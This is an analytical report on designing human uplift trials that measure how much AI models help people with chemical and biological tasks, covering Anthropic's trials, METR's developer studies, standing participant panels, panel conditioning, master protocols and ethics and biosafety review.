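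The virology protocol trial is the most informative of the set, because several groups did the same task and graders used the same marking scheme. The participants had doctoral-level training in biology but no background in weapons. They had to describe every stage of a difficult, already published procedure, and graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and their best protocol had two. They did significantly better than the control arm.

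It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the model. People with Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those with the newer Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6. Either the older model was more useful for this task, or chance and differences in trial conditions moved the average by a whole failure. The Opus 4.5 group had four days for the same 16 hours of work, which may have given people more time to think between sessions. Anthropic warns that such differences may explain some of the results. Its description of the trial also does not indicate that it assigned people to the groups at random.

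Like Anthropic, Meta has run an uplift trial before releasing a model. Its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models describes a study in which pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictional biological or chemical attack, with either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. The study found no significant uplift. Meta needed the result before the launch because it was publishing the model's weights. OpenAI's January 2024 trial, by contrast, tested GPT-4, which had been on sale since March 2023.

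Some of Anthropic's releases have relied on trials of other models. Anthropic writes that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. When it released Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Relying on another model's trials saves a great deal of work, but the risk assessment then also depends on how the two models compare. If the released Mythos 5 was more useful than the checkpoint its testers used, then judging Opus 5 to be no more dangerous than Mythos 5 is less reassuring than it seems.

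Anthropic took a similar view of Opus 5.5 in September. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 in this area, with several of the same weaknesses. Anthropic later compared work done with Mythos 5.2 against work done with Opus 5.5, so people did take part in an exercise in this case.

### Fewer people without the model

The control arms in Anthropic's trials have shrunk. Eleven people worked without AI in the Opus 4.5 trial, six in the Mythos Preview trial and three in the Mythos 5 chemistry trial. Neither the Mythos 5.1 exercise nor the published results for Mythos 5.2 include anyone who worked without the model.

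One likely reason is that Anthropic now needs to assess a different risk. Its safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as if they had crossed it, so another trial comparing people with and without AI would probably not change the safeguards. The higher threshold concerns new weapons and depends on whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

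In the crop exercise, teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, and independent experts graded the plans. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI models. Some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the rest were generalists. If the model can replace specialist knowledge, the generalist teams should do as well as the specialist teams. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic considers this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might be close to the higher threshold.

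Because protecting crops is beneficial work, Anthropic didn't have to work around refusals and could run the exercise on the final version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards in place. This removes the need for a helpful-only checkpoint and a bridging test. But the developer has to assume that skill at a harmless task carries over to a dangerous one, and has to wait for the final model, which leaves little time before the launch.

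But every team in the exercise had the model, so the result suggests that specialist knowledge mattered little once everyone had AI. It doesn't show that a generalist with AI can match a specialist without it, because no specialist team worked without AI. There were also only six teams, and if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

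Without a control arm, Anthropic has relied on estimates of what people could have done without the model. Graders estimated that the crop plans made with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. For the work done with Mythos 5.2, the estimate was 15 days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The tasks were different, which is probably the main reason the estimate was so much higher for Mythos 5 than for its successor, so the estimates cannot show a trend across all three models.

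Anthropic also asked participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise whether they could have finished within 16 hours without the model. Thirteen of the 16 people in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other believed they could not. They may be right, but none of them tried working without it, and experts can misjudge what people manage without AI. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial made this mistake.

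The Mythos 5.2 exercise was large enough to include a proper control arm. If Anthropic had given half of its 32 participants only the internet, eight in each scenario, its control arm would have been the largest in the table. But fewer people would then have used the model, so the exercise would have given a less precise estimate of the best work people can do with it.

Developers must also decide what the control arm may use. Anthropic says that for Mythos Preview it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. An ordinary internet connection in 2026 does not reproduce those conditions, because search engines now offer AI answers and many websites contain text written by AI. If the control arm can see this material, it will do better than people could have in 2023, and the trial will understate uplift as Anthropic defines it. A developer could add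 a group with an older AI model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, to measure how much the new release adds to what people can already use.

### A conclusion that rests on a few experts

The public evidence supports Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold. No expert rated the model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 saw no clear advance over it. But this evidence comes largely from the subjective judgments of a few people.

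The chemistry ratings show how fragile a median of three scores can be. Experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0, so the median was 3. A fourth score of 0 would have lowered the median to 1.5.

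The experts may have disagreed so widely because they asked different questions, differed in their skill with the model, or had different standards for what counts as help. More experts would make it easier to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic could also have several experts work through the same scenario and then grade one another's results without knowing whose they were. Both changes would add days or weeks to the schedule, but the delay is easier to accommodate when testing is done on a checkpoint.

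Automated tests cannot easily replace this work. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its judgments relied increasingly on subjective assessment, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. It also said it had found mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Independent review would be another safeguard. METR examined Opus 5.5 before release and published its own summary, although Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text. Anthropic published no comparable outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks. An outside expert with access to the participants' work, the grades and each checkpoint's scores could check within days whether the evidence supported the conclusion, without running a new trial.

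A reviewer would also need to know what result would have led to a different decision. For the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic named a figure, the average of 1.8 critical failures. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the higher threshold, but complains that it is unclear what score would have counted. He doubts that this way of testing will give warning before a model crosses the threshold.

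## Standing panels of vetted participants

An early checkpoint saves time only if participants are ready to work with it. A standing panel is a pool of people whom a research team has already recruited, screened and trained, and who have agreed to start a trial at short notice. It could save six weeks, because advertising for participants after a model arrives would stretch a fully prepared laboratory trial from 11 weeks to 17.

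### From application to retirement

Recruiting for a panel is much like recruiting for a single trial, except that it is continuous. Hong and colleagues found their participants through adverts at local universities and on social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and a panel could use the same channels. Applicants would take one test of their knowledge of the subject and another of their skill with AI, since being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. Staff would then confirm each applicant's identity, check their background and have them sign confidentiality terms. They would provide safety training and an introduction to AI models immediately afterwards, so that neither takes up time once a new model is released.

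While members wait, the team contacts them every month or so to ask when they are free and whether anything relevant has changed, such as a new job or a biology course. When a model is ready, a computer draws names at random from the members who can start, then randomly assigns them to the model arm or the control arm. The random draw stops staff from picking the members they expect to do well. It doesn't make the panel typical of the wider population, and people who can begin weeks of work at a few days' notice are more likely to be students or between jobs.

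A team would need separate panels for different questions, because a result from novices is weak evidence of what an expert could do with the same model.

| | Novices | Trained biologists | Security professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People with almost no laboratory experience | People with a doctorate in biology but no weapons background | People who test computer systems for a living |
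| What a trial can show | Whether a model makes up for missing training | Whether a model fills gaps in specialist knowledge | Whether a model makes a skilled attacker faster or more capable |
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk laboratory work and short written plans | Long written protocols | Exercises on isolated computer networks |
| Can members return? | Not for laboratory work | Yes, with new tasks | Yes, with new tasks, if they will still work without AI |

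A team could move novices who have finished a laboratory trial to an intermediate panel. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, and a former novice with 156 hours in a laboratory comes close to that description. However, these panel members would all have learned the same few techniques.

### Vetting people who will use a model without refusals

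Participants in a trial of a pre-release checkpoint may use a secret model that does not refuse requests. A member could carelessly reveal the product before its launch or deliberately seek the model's help with a real attack. Vetting therefore has to cover identity, criminal record, links to violent groups, work for rival developers, and investments that early access to a model might influence. The confidentiality terms should cover the model's existence, its answers and the trial's tasks. They should also name someone outside the company to whom members may report safety problems.

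The nearest existing arrangement vets organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites those doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted Mythos model through two verification programmes. An organisation usually has premises, its own staff checks and a reputation to protect, whereas a panel would admit individuals, many of them students. The biology programme was also hard to copy at first. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, R&D World reported that the company had developed the programme with the US government but had not published the eligibility criteria.

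A background check can't reveal what someone will do later, so controlling the room where participants work matters as much as vetting them. In the Active Site trial, participants could use the AI models only during sessions and only on laptops and phones that the team provided. For an unreleased model, a team would also want to ban personal phones, record every conversation and have someone ready to cut off access. Panel members would then have to attend in person, which limits the panel to people who live nearby.

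Vetting makes participants even less like the real attackers they stand in for, because a strict background check removes some of the applicants who most resemble attackers. A team has little choice about this, but it can decide how many people learn to get dangerous help from a model. If a team ran six large novice trials a year, each with a helpful-only model and a realistic scenario, more than 500 people in the model arms could gain that experience. It would be safer to give novices harmless tasks that require similar skills and keep the realistic scenarios for a small panel of biologists.

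### How many people to keep on file

A 150-person trial needs a panel of 600 if a quarter of members can start within a week and everyone who starts also finishes. But in the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants (16%) left early or missed more than four of the 39 sessions. The table shows how the numbers grow once a team allows for such losses.

| What the team needs | People |
|---|---|
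| Participants who attend nearly every session | 150 |
| Starters, if 16% fall short | 179 |
| Members on file, if exactly a quarter can start | 716 |
| Members on file for a 95% chance of 179 starters | about 800 |
| New people a year for six novice trials | about 1,070 |

The panel needs 800 members rather than 716 because a quarter is only the average share who are free. With 716 members, fewer than 179 would be free about half the time. The figure of 800 optimistically assumes that each member's availability is independent of the others'. Active Site's trial ran from late June to late August, and 81% of its participants were undergraduates. Most of a student panel would be unavailable at once during an exam period. A written trial of two or three days should lose fewer participants, so it could start with fewer.

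Six trials a year would use up more novices than the 800 on the panel. With about 1,070 people joining and leaving each year, the average member would wait nine months for a trial. Some would take a laboratory course or move away in that time, so the team would have to screen people again just before each draw. It would probably also have to pay them to stay on call. An assumed retainer of $50 a month would cost $480,000 a year for 800 members, about a quarter of what the whole Active Site trial cost.

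Panels of experts can be much smaller. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported two biology trials with places for 38 people in total. If a quarter of members were available at a time, a panel of about 150 biologists could fill those places. With six rounds a year, each member would take part once or twice. A panel this small works only if members can take part in more than one round.

Finding experts may be harder than keeping them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and got answers from only about 2% of the people it emailed, although it paid most participants, $200 on average. At that rate, a team would have to email 10,000 security professionals to hear from 200, and it would still have to vet them and ask for several days' work. METR had far more success among its own staff and their contacts. Recruiting through personal networks will fill a panel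 faster, but the panelists will know one another and may discuss the tasks.

### What changes when members return

Novices can learn a lot in a single laboratory trial. By the end of Active Site's eight-week trial, 95 of the 153 participants had successfully grown human cells, including 42 of the 76 who had no AI. Most had never done anything like it. If the team had invited these people back to test the next model, many would have passed that task whether or not the model helped them.

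Members learn less from shorter trials, but they still learn what a task involves and how graders mark it. Survey researchers call it panel conditioning when people answer or behave differently because they have taken part before. The size of this effect in surveys is a poor guide to its size in an uplift trial, because an opinion survey takes minutes while a trial gives people hours or weeks of practice.

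Conditioning can distort comparisons between trials even when the team assigns people at random. Suppose 20% of first-time participants pass a task without AI and 30% pass with it. When members return for a similar task, 35% pass without AI and 40% with it. The two groups within each trial are comparable, but the measured uplift has fallen from ten percentage points to five with no change in the model. If the second trial had used a new model with the same capabilities, someone comparing the results might conclude that it was safer than the old one.

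Members who had the model in one trial may also remember what they learned from it and bring that knowledge into the control arm of the next. The team can spread these members evenly across the new arms by grouping everyone by their previous arm and randomizing within each group. This keeps the new comparison fair, but the control arm would still know more than a group that had never used the model for such a task.

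Knowing about earlier results may change people's behaviour too. In METR's survey, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work. METR weakly favours the explanation that staff lowered their answers because they knew developers in its earlier research had overestimated the benefit. Panel members who read about their own trial might likewise trust a model less or check its answers more carefully.

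A team could measure conditioning by mixing first-time and returning members in every trial, but it would need to combine results from several trials. If a 75-person control arm were split evenly between the two groups, and 20% of new members and 30% of returning members passed, the 95% confidence interval around that ten-point gap would extend almost 20 points either way. Combining six such trials would narrow it to about eight points either way. After a year or so, the team would know roughly how far to trust results from returning members, if the tasks stayed similar.

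Even when members learn nothing, the people who stay may differ from those who leave. In the Active Site trial, almost equal numbers fell short on attendance, 13 in the model arm and 12 in the control arm. But on the cell-growing task, the model arm's lead was statistically significant only among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, not among all 153. A panel of people who stayed through several trials would consist entirely of such reliable members, so it could overstate how much an ordinary person gains.

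### METR's developers and the refusal to work without AI

METR's experiments on software development are the best evidence of what happens when researchers bring participants back. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

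METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. AI seems to have gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up. Better models could explain this, but so could another half-year of practice with AI or a different choice of tasks. A panel that tested a new model with returning members would face the same uncertainty.

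The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The gap between this and the returning developers' 18% is weak evidence that having taken part before made a difference. The newcomers' interval lies entirely inside the returning developers' interval, so chance could easily explain the gap. The newcomers also came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature.

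METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but it thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

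Refusals like these tend to make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose three in ten people rely heavily on AI and would gain 30 points from it, while the rest would gain 10. The average gain is 16 points, but if all the heavy users decline to join because they might have to work without AI, the trial will measure 10. The missing users matter most in a study of misuse, because a determined attacker would probably use AI heavily too.

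Paying people more might help. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that suggests a bonus of about $2,900 for a month in the control arm. METR treats the figure as weak evidence because answers varied enormously and an AI model had estimated the salaries. METR also expects that trials could become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

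For its next experiments, METR is considering shorter and more intensive sessions, possibly at higher pay. It may also give developers fixed tasks, so they can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. Another option is to assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. METR expects this to make developers less likely to hold back tasks, but to deter even more people from taking part because they might have to work without AI the whole time. The statistical disadvantage of this design, compared with having each developer work both ways, depends on the size of the trial.

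For misuse trials, the lesson applies most directly to panels of security professionals, whose daily work is closest to that of METR's developers. A student who has never worked in a laboratory has no AI-assisted lab routine to give up. Misuse trials also already use fixed tasks. Active Site turned away anyone who refused random assignment, which is a sensible rule for any panel. The rule removes these people before they can unbalance the arms, but the panel still lacks the heavy AI users who left.

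### Choosing people by their skill with AI

Two biology novices can get very different amounts of help from the same model. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Practitioners suggested screening for AI skill during recruitment, balancing the arms by experience, training all participants, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. A panel makes all of these easier because the team can do the testing and training before a model arrives.

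How skilled participants should be at using AI depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. Another practitioner complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few years of practice. To estimate the help an average person gets now, a team should let AI skill vary as it does among the public. To estimate what a model might eventually make possible, it should choose or train people who use AI well but know little biology. Rising AI skill among panel members is a problem for the first kind of trial but an advantage for the second.

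Training may need to be longer than it has been. After Active Site's four-hour course, 40% of the model arm still never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although much of the work depended on judging what things looked like. Hong and colleagues think that more skilled novices might have done better. Their data offer only limited support for this. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, possibly because how someone uses a model matters more than how much they use it.

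The developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, so a skill test should measure what people achieve with AI rather than rely on their own ratings. The team running a panel could give each applicant a harmless problem and an hour with an older model, then score the result. If the team kept the same problems and model for years, average scores among new applicants would also show how fast the public's AI skill was rising. The problems would have to stay secret, and the model's developer would have to keep it available.

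### Pools that already exist

One alternative to keeping a panel is to hire experts through a contract supplier. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the participants in Anthropic's 2025 trial on acquiring a weapon came from two such firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. Contract experts suit written tasks that take a few days and need a small group of qualified people. The supplier handles recruitment, but the developer still has to vet participants before giving them access to a model without refusals. The developer should also ask whether they have done similar work for another AI company, because a supplier with many AI clients may send the same experts to all of them.

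Anthropic also invites some experts back to test successive models. Some of the specialists who examined Mythos Preview had also tested Opus 4.6, and they noticed that the newer model was better at using tools and at chemistry. Two of them gave a higher feasibility score to a scenario they had worked on before. The model may have improved the plan, or the experts may have improved it themselves because they had already thought the problem through. Returning experts are best at describing how two models differ, and giving them a new scenario would make their scores easier to interpret.

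A third source is people already working at the company. In 2026 Anthropic hired STEM Fellows, scientists who spend about three months in its San Francisco office. According to its advert, Anthropic wanted people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience who used Claude in their daily work, and paid them about $3,800 a week, or roughly $50,000 for the full term. Applicants went through a technical assessment, a take-home exercise and a conversation with a mentor. The advert describes work on evaluating Claude and applying it to science, but some fellows also helped test Mythos 5.1 for dangerous abilities.

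In that exercise the fellows tried to plan a biological attack under much the same instructions as outside experts. Anthropic reports that the model contributed substantially, but graders rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Such fellows suit open-ended tests of an unreleased model because they are on site and can start at once. They are less suitable for a trial that has to persuade outsiders, because Anthropic pays them, chose them partly for their familiarity with Claude, and had no group of fellows work without the model. The fellowship ran only from 15 June to 15 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a week after it ended.

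Online panels offer far more people. *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026), written for the recruitment company Prolific, describes a study of political persuasion for an AI safety organisation that asked to remain anonymous. It reports that the study recruited more than 76,000 people in the UK in nine weeks, and that they held over 91,000 conversations with 19 models on more than 700 topics. At that average pace, recruiting 150 people would take about three hours.

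Persuasion research suits standing panels unusually well because anyone with political opinions can take part, a conversation takes little time, and one study can test many models at once. Even so, Prolific had to admit people from its waiting list because its UK pool was too small. Some participants had to return for follow-up sessions, and Prolific's staff sent reminders and answered questions to keep them involved. Denison's account is a sales case study and gives no retention rate, so it is better evidence of how fast a company can recruit participants than of how many return.

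Online panels are a poor choice for secret models or dangerous tasks, because a participant at home can photograph the screen. They also make it hard to keep a control arm from using AI. Active Site blocked AI tools on its own laptops and network, but four of the 76 people in its control arm still reported using AI occasionally. A team that recruits online can ask participants not to use AI, but cannot block it on their personal phones and computers.

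## Reusable protocols and ethics approval obtained in advance

A panel that can start within a week saves little time if an ethics board needs six weeks to approve the trial. A master protocol can remove most of that wait. The team writes a single trial plan, and the board approves it, before anyone knows which models the team will test. The team then tests one model after another under the same plan. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers use master protocols to compare several drugs without designing a new trial for each.

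### What the plan fixes and what it leaves open

The plan should settle everything that doesn't depend on the model. The table below shows how a team might divide the work.

| Part of the trial | Fixed in the master protocol | Filled in for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Who qualifies, how staff screen them, and the most people the team may enrol | How many take part this time |
| Tasks | A bank of approved tasks and a rule for choosing among them | The version chosen |
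| Model arm | The kinds of model and tools allowed, and how staff control access | The exact model, its tools and its settings |
| Control arm | What people may use and how staff block AI | An updated list of blocked sites |
| Grading | Marking scheme, pass marks and blinding | The graders |
| Analysis | Main outcome, statistical method and computer code | Nothing |
| Stopping rules | Events that pause or end a trial | Nothing |
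| Timing | Length of the training and the sessions | Start and end dates |

In Active Site's 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues similarly left the choice of model open, adding new models as they came out. A master protocol would also allow new models between trials, but would keep one model version fixed within each trial.

A team should write the stopping rules before the first trial, before it has any results that could influence them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations presented at a machine-learning workshop, advises setting numerical limits in advance, such as a maximum number of dropouts in each arm. Crossing a limit would trigger a review, a pause in enrolment or an end to data collection. A misuse trial also needs security rules, such as an immediate pause if someone copies an unreleased model's answers out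 of the building. The rules should also specify who tells the developer, and how soon, if participants do far better with the model than expected.

Pass marks are hard to set before anyone has attempted the tasks. Besides relaxing an entry rule on the second day, Active Site lowered one requirement for passing before the first samples came in and another after the last session, though before anyone had learned who was in which arm. Such changes are reasonable in a first trial, but in a series they would make it impossible to tell whether a higher pass rate came from a better model or an easier test. A team should therefore run one full trial first and base its master protocol on the results.

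### Approving the plan once

To approve a master protocol, an institutional review board (the US term for an ethics board for research with people) would have to approve a range of possible trials. For example, it might allow up to 1,070 adults over 12 months to use any general-purpose language model on any task in the bank. Each later change would follow one of the routes below, which are suggestions, not existing rules.

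| Change | Route |
|---|---|
| A new model of similar ability, or new dates | Notify the board |
| A new advert, or a new task of the same kind and hazard | Amendment that one reviewer can approve |
| Video recording of participants | Amendment and a new consent form |
| A more hazardous task | Full review by the ethics board, with separate biosafety and information-hazard reviews |
| A much more capable model | Full review by the ethics board and a separate information-hazard review |
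| A different kind of participant, such as trained biologists in place of novices | Full review by the ethics board |

US rules allow expedited review of minor changes, in which an ethics board's chair or an experienced member can approve the change without a meeting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), this reviewer has all the full board's powers except rejecting the research, which requires the full review procedure.

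The rules do not define "minor", and institutions write their own definitions, although SACHRP (2011), a committee that advises the US health department, recommended one. Oregon State University's *Expedited Review* counts a change as minor if it does not substantially alter the risk to participants or the study's design, and adds no more than 10% to the number of participants. Under that rule, a team with approval for 150 people could add 15 by the quick route, but not a new arm of 75. The team should therefore request approval at the outset for enough participants to cover the whole series. In the example above, six novice trials a year would need 1,070 people, allowing for dropouts.

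Researchers already routinely amend earlier submissions for simpler studies. RAND's board cleared the interview study by Paskov and colleagues as exempt under a 2024 reference number ending in "MOD-06", which suggests the study was the sixth modification of an earlier submission.

The hardest change to define is a "much more capable" model. The board could hold a full review whenever the developer cannot rule out, in its own safety assessment, that a model has crossed a new danger threshold. It could also hold one whenever the new model does much better than the last one in an automated test of the trial's task, without human help. Either trigger would delay trials of the most worrying models, which most need quick ones. If the review took six weeks and began only when the model arrived, a fully prepared laboratory trial would take 17 weeks instead of 11. A developer usually knows months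 ahead that a large model is coming, so it could book the board's meeting while the model is still training.

Participants' consent is harder to obtain in advance than the board's approval. The revised federal rules introduced "broad consent" to unspecified future research, but UNC's summary of the changes, *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, lists it as an option for secondary research, which reuses existing data or samples. A panel member can agree in advance to be contacted and screened, then sign a short form for each trial. If the model is secret, the form need not name it but should describe what it can do, what the team will record and who will see the recordings.

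### Whether the law requires a board at all

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, often does not apply to a trial that a company pays for. According to the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?*, it covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a participating federal agency. HHS, the US health department, gives certain privately funded research in private institutions as an example of work outside the rules. A developer testing its own model on paid volunteers in its own office would usually fit that description.

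A trial supported by the Commerce Department would come under that department's version of the Common Rule, including the provisions in eCFR's *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research*. A trial with a university partner may also have to follow the federal rules because, according to HHS's *Assurance Process*, institutions can choose to apply their federal commitments to all their research with people, whoever funds it. State law can also apply the federal standards to privately funded research, as Maryland's does.

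Teams have reasons to seek approval even when nobody requires it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review to help establish that this kind of research is legitimate, and many journals will not publish research on people without it. Active Site had a commercial board approve its protocol and every amendment.

Where the Common Rule does apply, some short written trials may be exempt from most of it. The exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and painless. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) says the exemption is meant for research where a board's review would probably add little protection. The University of Northern Colorado's *Exempt Comparison Chart* quotes the conditions: participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and researchers must collect the data through spoken or written answers or recordings.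 The study must also meet at least one further condition, such as keeping the answers anonymous.

A two-hour planning exercise on a harmless subject could qualify for exemption, unlike eight weeks of laboratory work. If the exercise involved planning an attack, a leaked plan with a participant's name on it could seriously harm that person, so the team would need to keep the answers anonymous or accept a limited review. A longer written trial might still qualify for expedited review from the start if it posed no more than minimal risk to participants.

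The revised Common Rule generally requires a single ethics board to review research conducted at several US sites, with a compliance date of 20 January 2020 (Federal Register, 2017). The requirement does not apply to privately funded teams outside the Common Rule, but they can still agree to rely on one board. This would suit a master protocol shared by several laboratories, because an amendment would need only one decision.

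The UK also has no general law requiring ethics review of an uplift trial with healthy volunteers outside the National Health Service. Specific laws cover medicine trials and research involving human tissue or adults who cannot consent, and universities and public funders usually require review of other research with people. A private company could legally run a written trial without review by an ethics board, although data protection law would still apply to its recordings of participants.

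### Biosafety and hazardous information

An ethics board mainly protects participants, so a separate group of reviewers needs to assess whether the laboratory work is safe, and another whether the results are safe to publish.

A biosafety committee examines the materials, rooms and procedures. Its approval may be legally required even when ethics review is not. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Active Site ran its trial, requires a permit for recombinant DNA work regardless of who funds the work. UK rules on genetically modified organisms apply to both public and private laboratories.

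This clearance should carry over easily from one model to the next, because a new model does not change which materials are available, though it may change what people try to do with them. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task is unsafe if its materials could become hazardous when someone combines them, even if the instructions never call for that. For a master protocol, the committee should therefore approve the full list of materials and consider mistakes that participants might make with any of them, including those a model might suggest.

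Hazardous information usually has no official reviewer, so teams appoint their own. Before a trial, the reviewers decide whether the tasks and marking scheme are safe to share, and they review the results when those arrive. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that advisory boards should include experts from the relevant field, such as national security advisers for a study of bioterrorism. Practitioners also favoured tiered access, in which a few vetted readers see the full results and everyone else sees a summary.

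A standing board could agree on the contents of that summary before the first trial. It might always publish the number of people in each arm, the pass rates and the model's version, and keep the participants' plans and conversations restricted. This would shorten the review after each trial and make it harder to hide an awkward result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix, but it does not cover everything such a study may need to report. A board that clears repeated trials for the same companies would also be more credible without funders' representatives. Two of Active Site's funders, one of them an industry body, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

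### Two precedents from outbreaks

Medical researchers have faced the same problem with epidemics, which can peak before a new study gets approval. After the outbreaks of MERS and H7N9 influenza in 2012 and 2013, the research network ISARIC and the World Health Organization prepared a protocol for studying patients with any severe new infection. A UK ethics committee approved the British version in 2013. The researchers activated it on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK confirmed its first covid-19 cases, and by 19 April they had enrolled more than 20,000 hospital patients.

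The ISARIC protocol left the disease unspecified and fixed most other things, much as an uplift protocol would leave the model unspecified. It also let hospitals choose how much to collect, from basic records to repeated samples. An uplift protocol could likewise offer a two-day written trial and a full laboratory trial under the same approval. However, the ISARIC study only observed patients and did not assign treatments, which made it easier to approve years in advance.

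RECOVERY, the UK's large trial that assigned patients to covid-19 treatments, had no protocol prepared in advance. Its researchers wrote the first draft on 10 March 2020, enrolled the first patient nine days later, and announced on 16 June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among the sickest patients. They added and dropped treatments by amending the same protocol, so they did not have to start again each time.

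RECOVERY is therefore better evidence for fast review and simple design than for advance approval. Regulators gave it priority, hospital staff filled in only short forms, and the main outcome was whether patients were alive after 28 days. No uplift trial has an outcome as easy to measure, and RECOVERY could recruit from thousands of patients already in hospital.

The comparison with RECOVERY is weakest on who bears the risk. When RECOVERY added a drug, the patients who took it were the people most likely to be harmed, and the ethics committee's job was to protect them. Adding a new AI model to an uplift trial barely changes the risk to participants, but it may endanger people outside the trial if the model leaks or a participant later misuses what they learned from it.

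Ethics boards are poorly placed to judge that danger. The Common Rule's approval criteria concern risks to participants, and boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks. A reviewer could therefore correctly approve a switch to a far more dangerous model as a minor change if the risk to participants stayed the same. For this reason, a more capable model should also trigger a review by the information-hazard board, which should have the power to stop the trial.

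Haste is also harder to justify for uplift trials than for trials during a pandemic, when each week of delay leads to more deaths. If an uplift trial runs late, the developer can often postpone the release. The case for a quick trial is strongest when the model will be released whether or not the trial is finished.

### Reusing tasks

A master protocol needs more tasks than one team can easily develop. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that organisations contribute to shared task libraries so that none has to bear the full cost. They also suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers before a trial how well each task represents the real danger and what a given result would mean. Recording their answers would make it harder to dismiss a task as unrealistic after an unwelcome result.

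Romero-Severson and colleagues offer criteria for choosing tasks for such a library. In order of importance, a task should be safe, hard enough that almost nobody in the control arm finishes it, and representative of what an attacker would need to do. It should also have segments that people can attempt separately and outcomes that staff can measure without relying on opinion.

Separate segments are especially useful for a series of trials, because a team can replace one that has become too easy and keep the rest. They also make the results easier to interpret. In Active Site's trial, participants could start some tasks only after passing an earlier one, so Hong and colleagues could not fully separate the model's effect on a later task from differences in who reached it.

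#### Equivalent versions

Reusing a task is risky because participants may return and answers may leak. A team can write several versions that require the same skills but have different details, as exam boards do, but it then has to show that the versions are equally hard. If about 20% of the control arm passes, measuring the difference in pass rates between two versions to within 5 percentage points would take about 490 people on each version, far more than any laboratory trial has recruited.

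It is cheaper to use two versions in every trial and randomly give each to half of each arm. Any difference in difficulty then affects both arms equally, so the comparison between them stays fair. If one version comes from the previous trial, the team can also compare the two trials' control arms on it, which gives some indication of whether people or the internet have changed.

#### Leaks and tasks that become too easy

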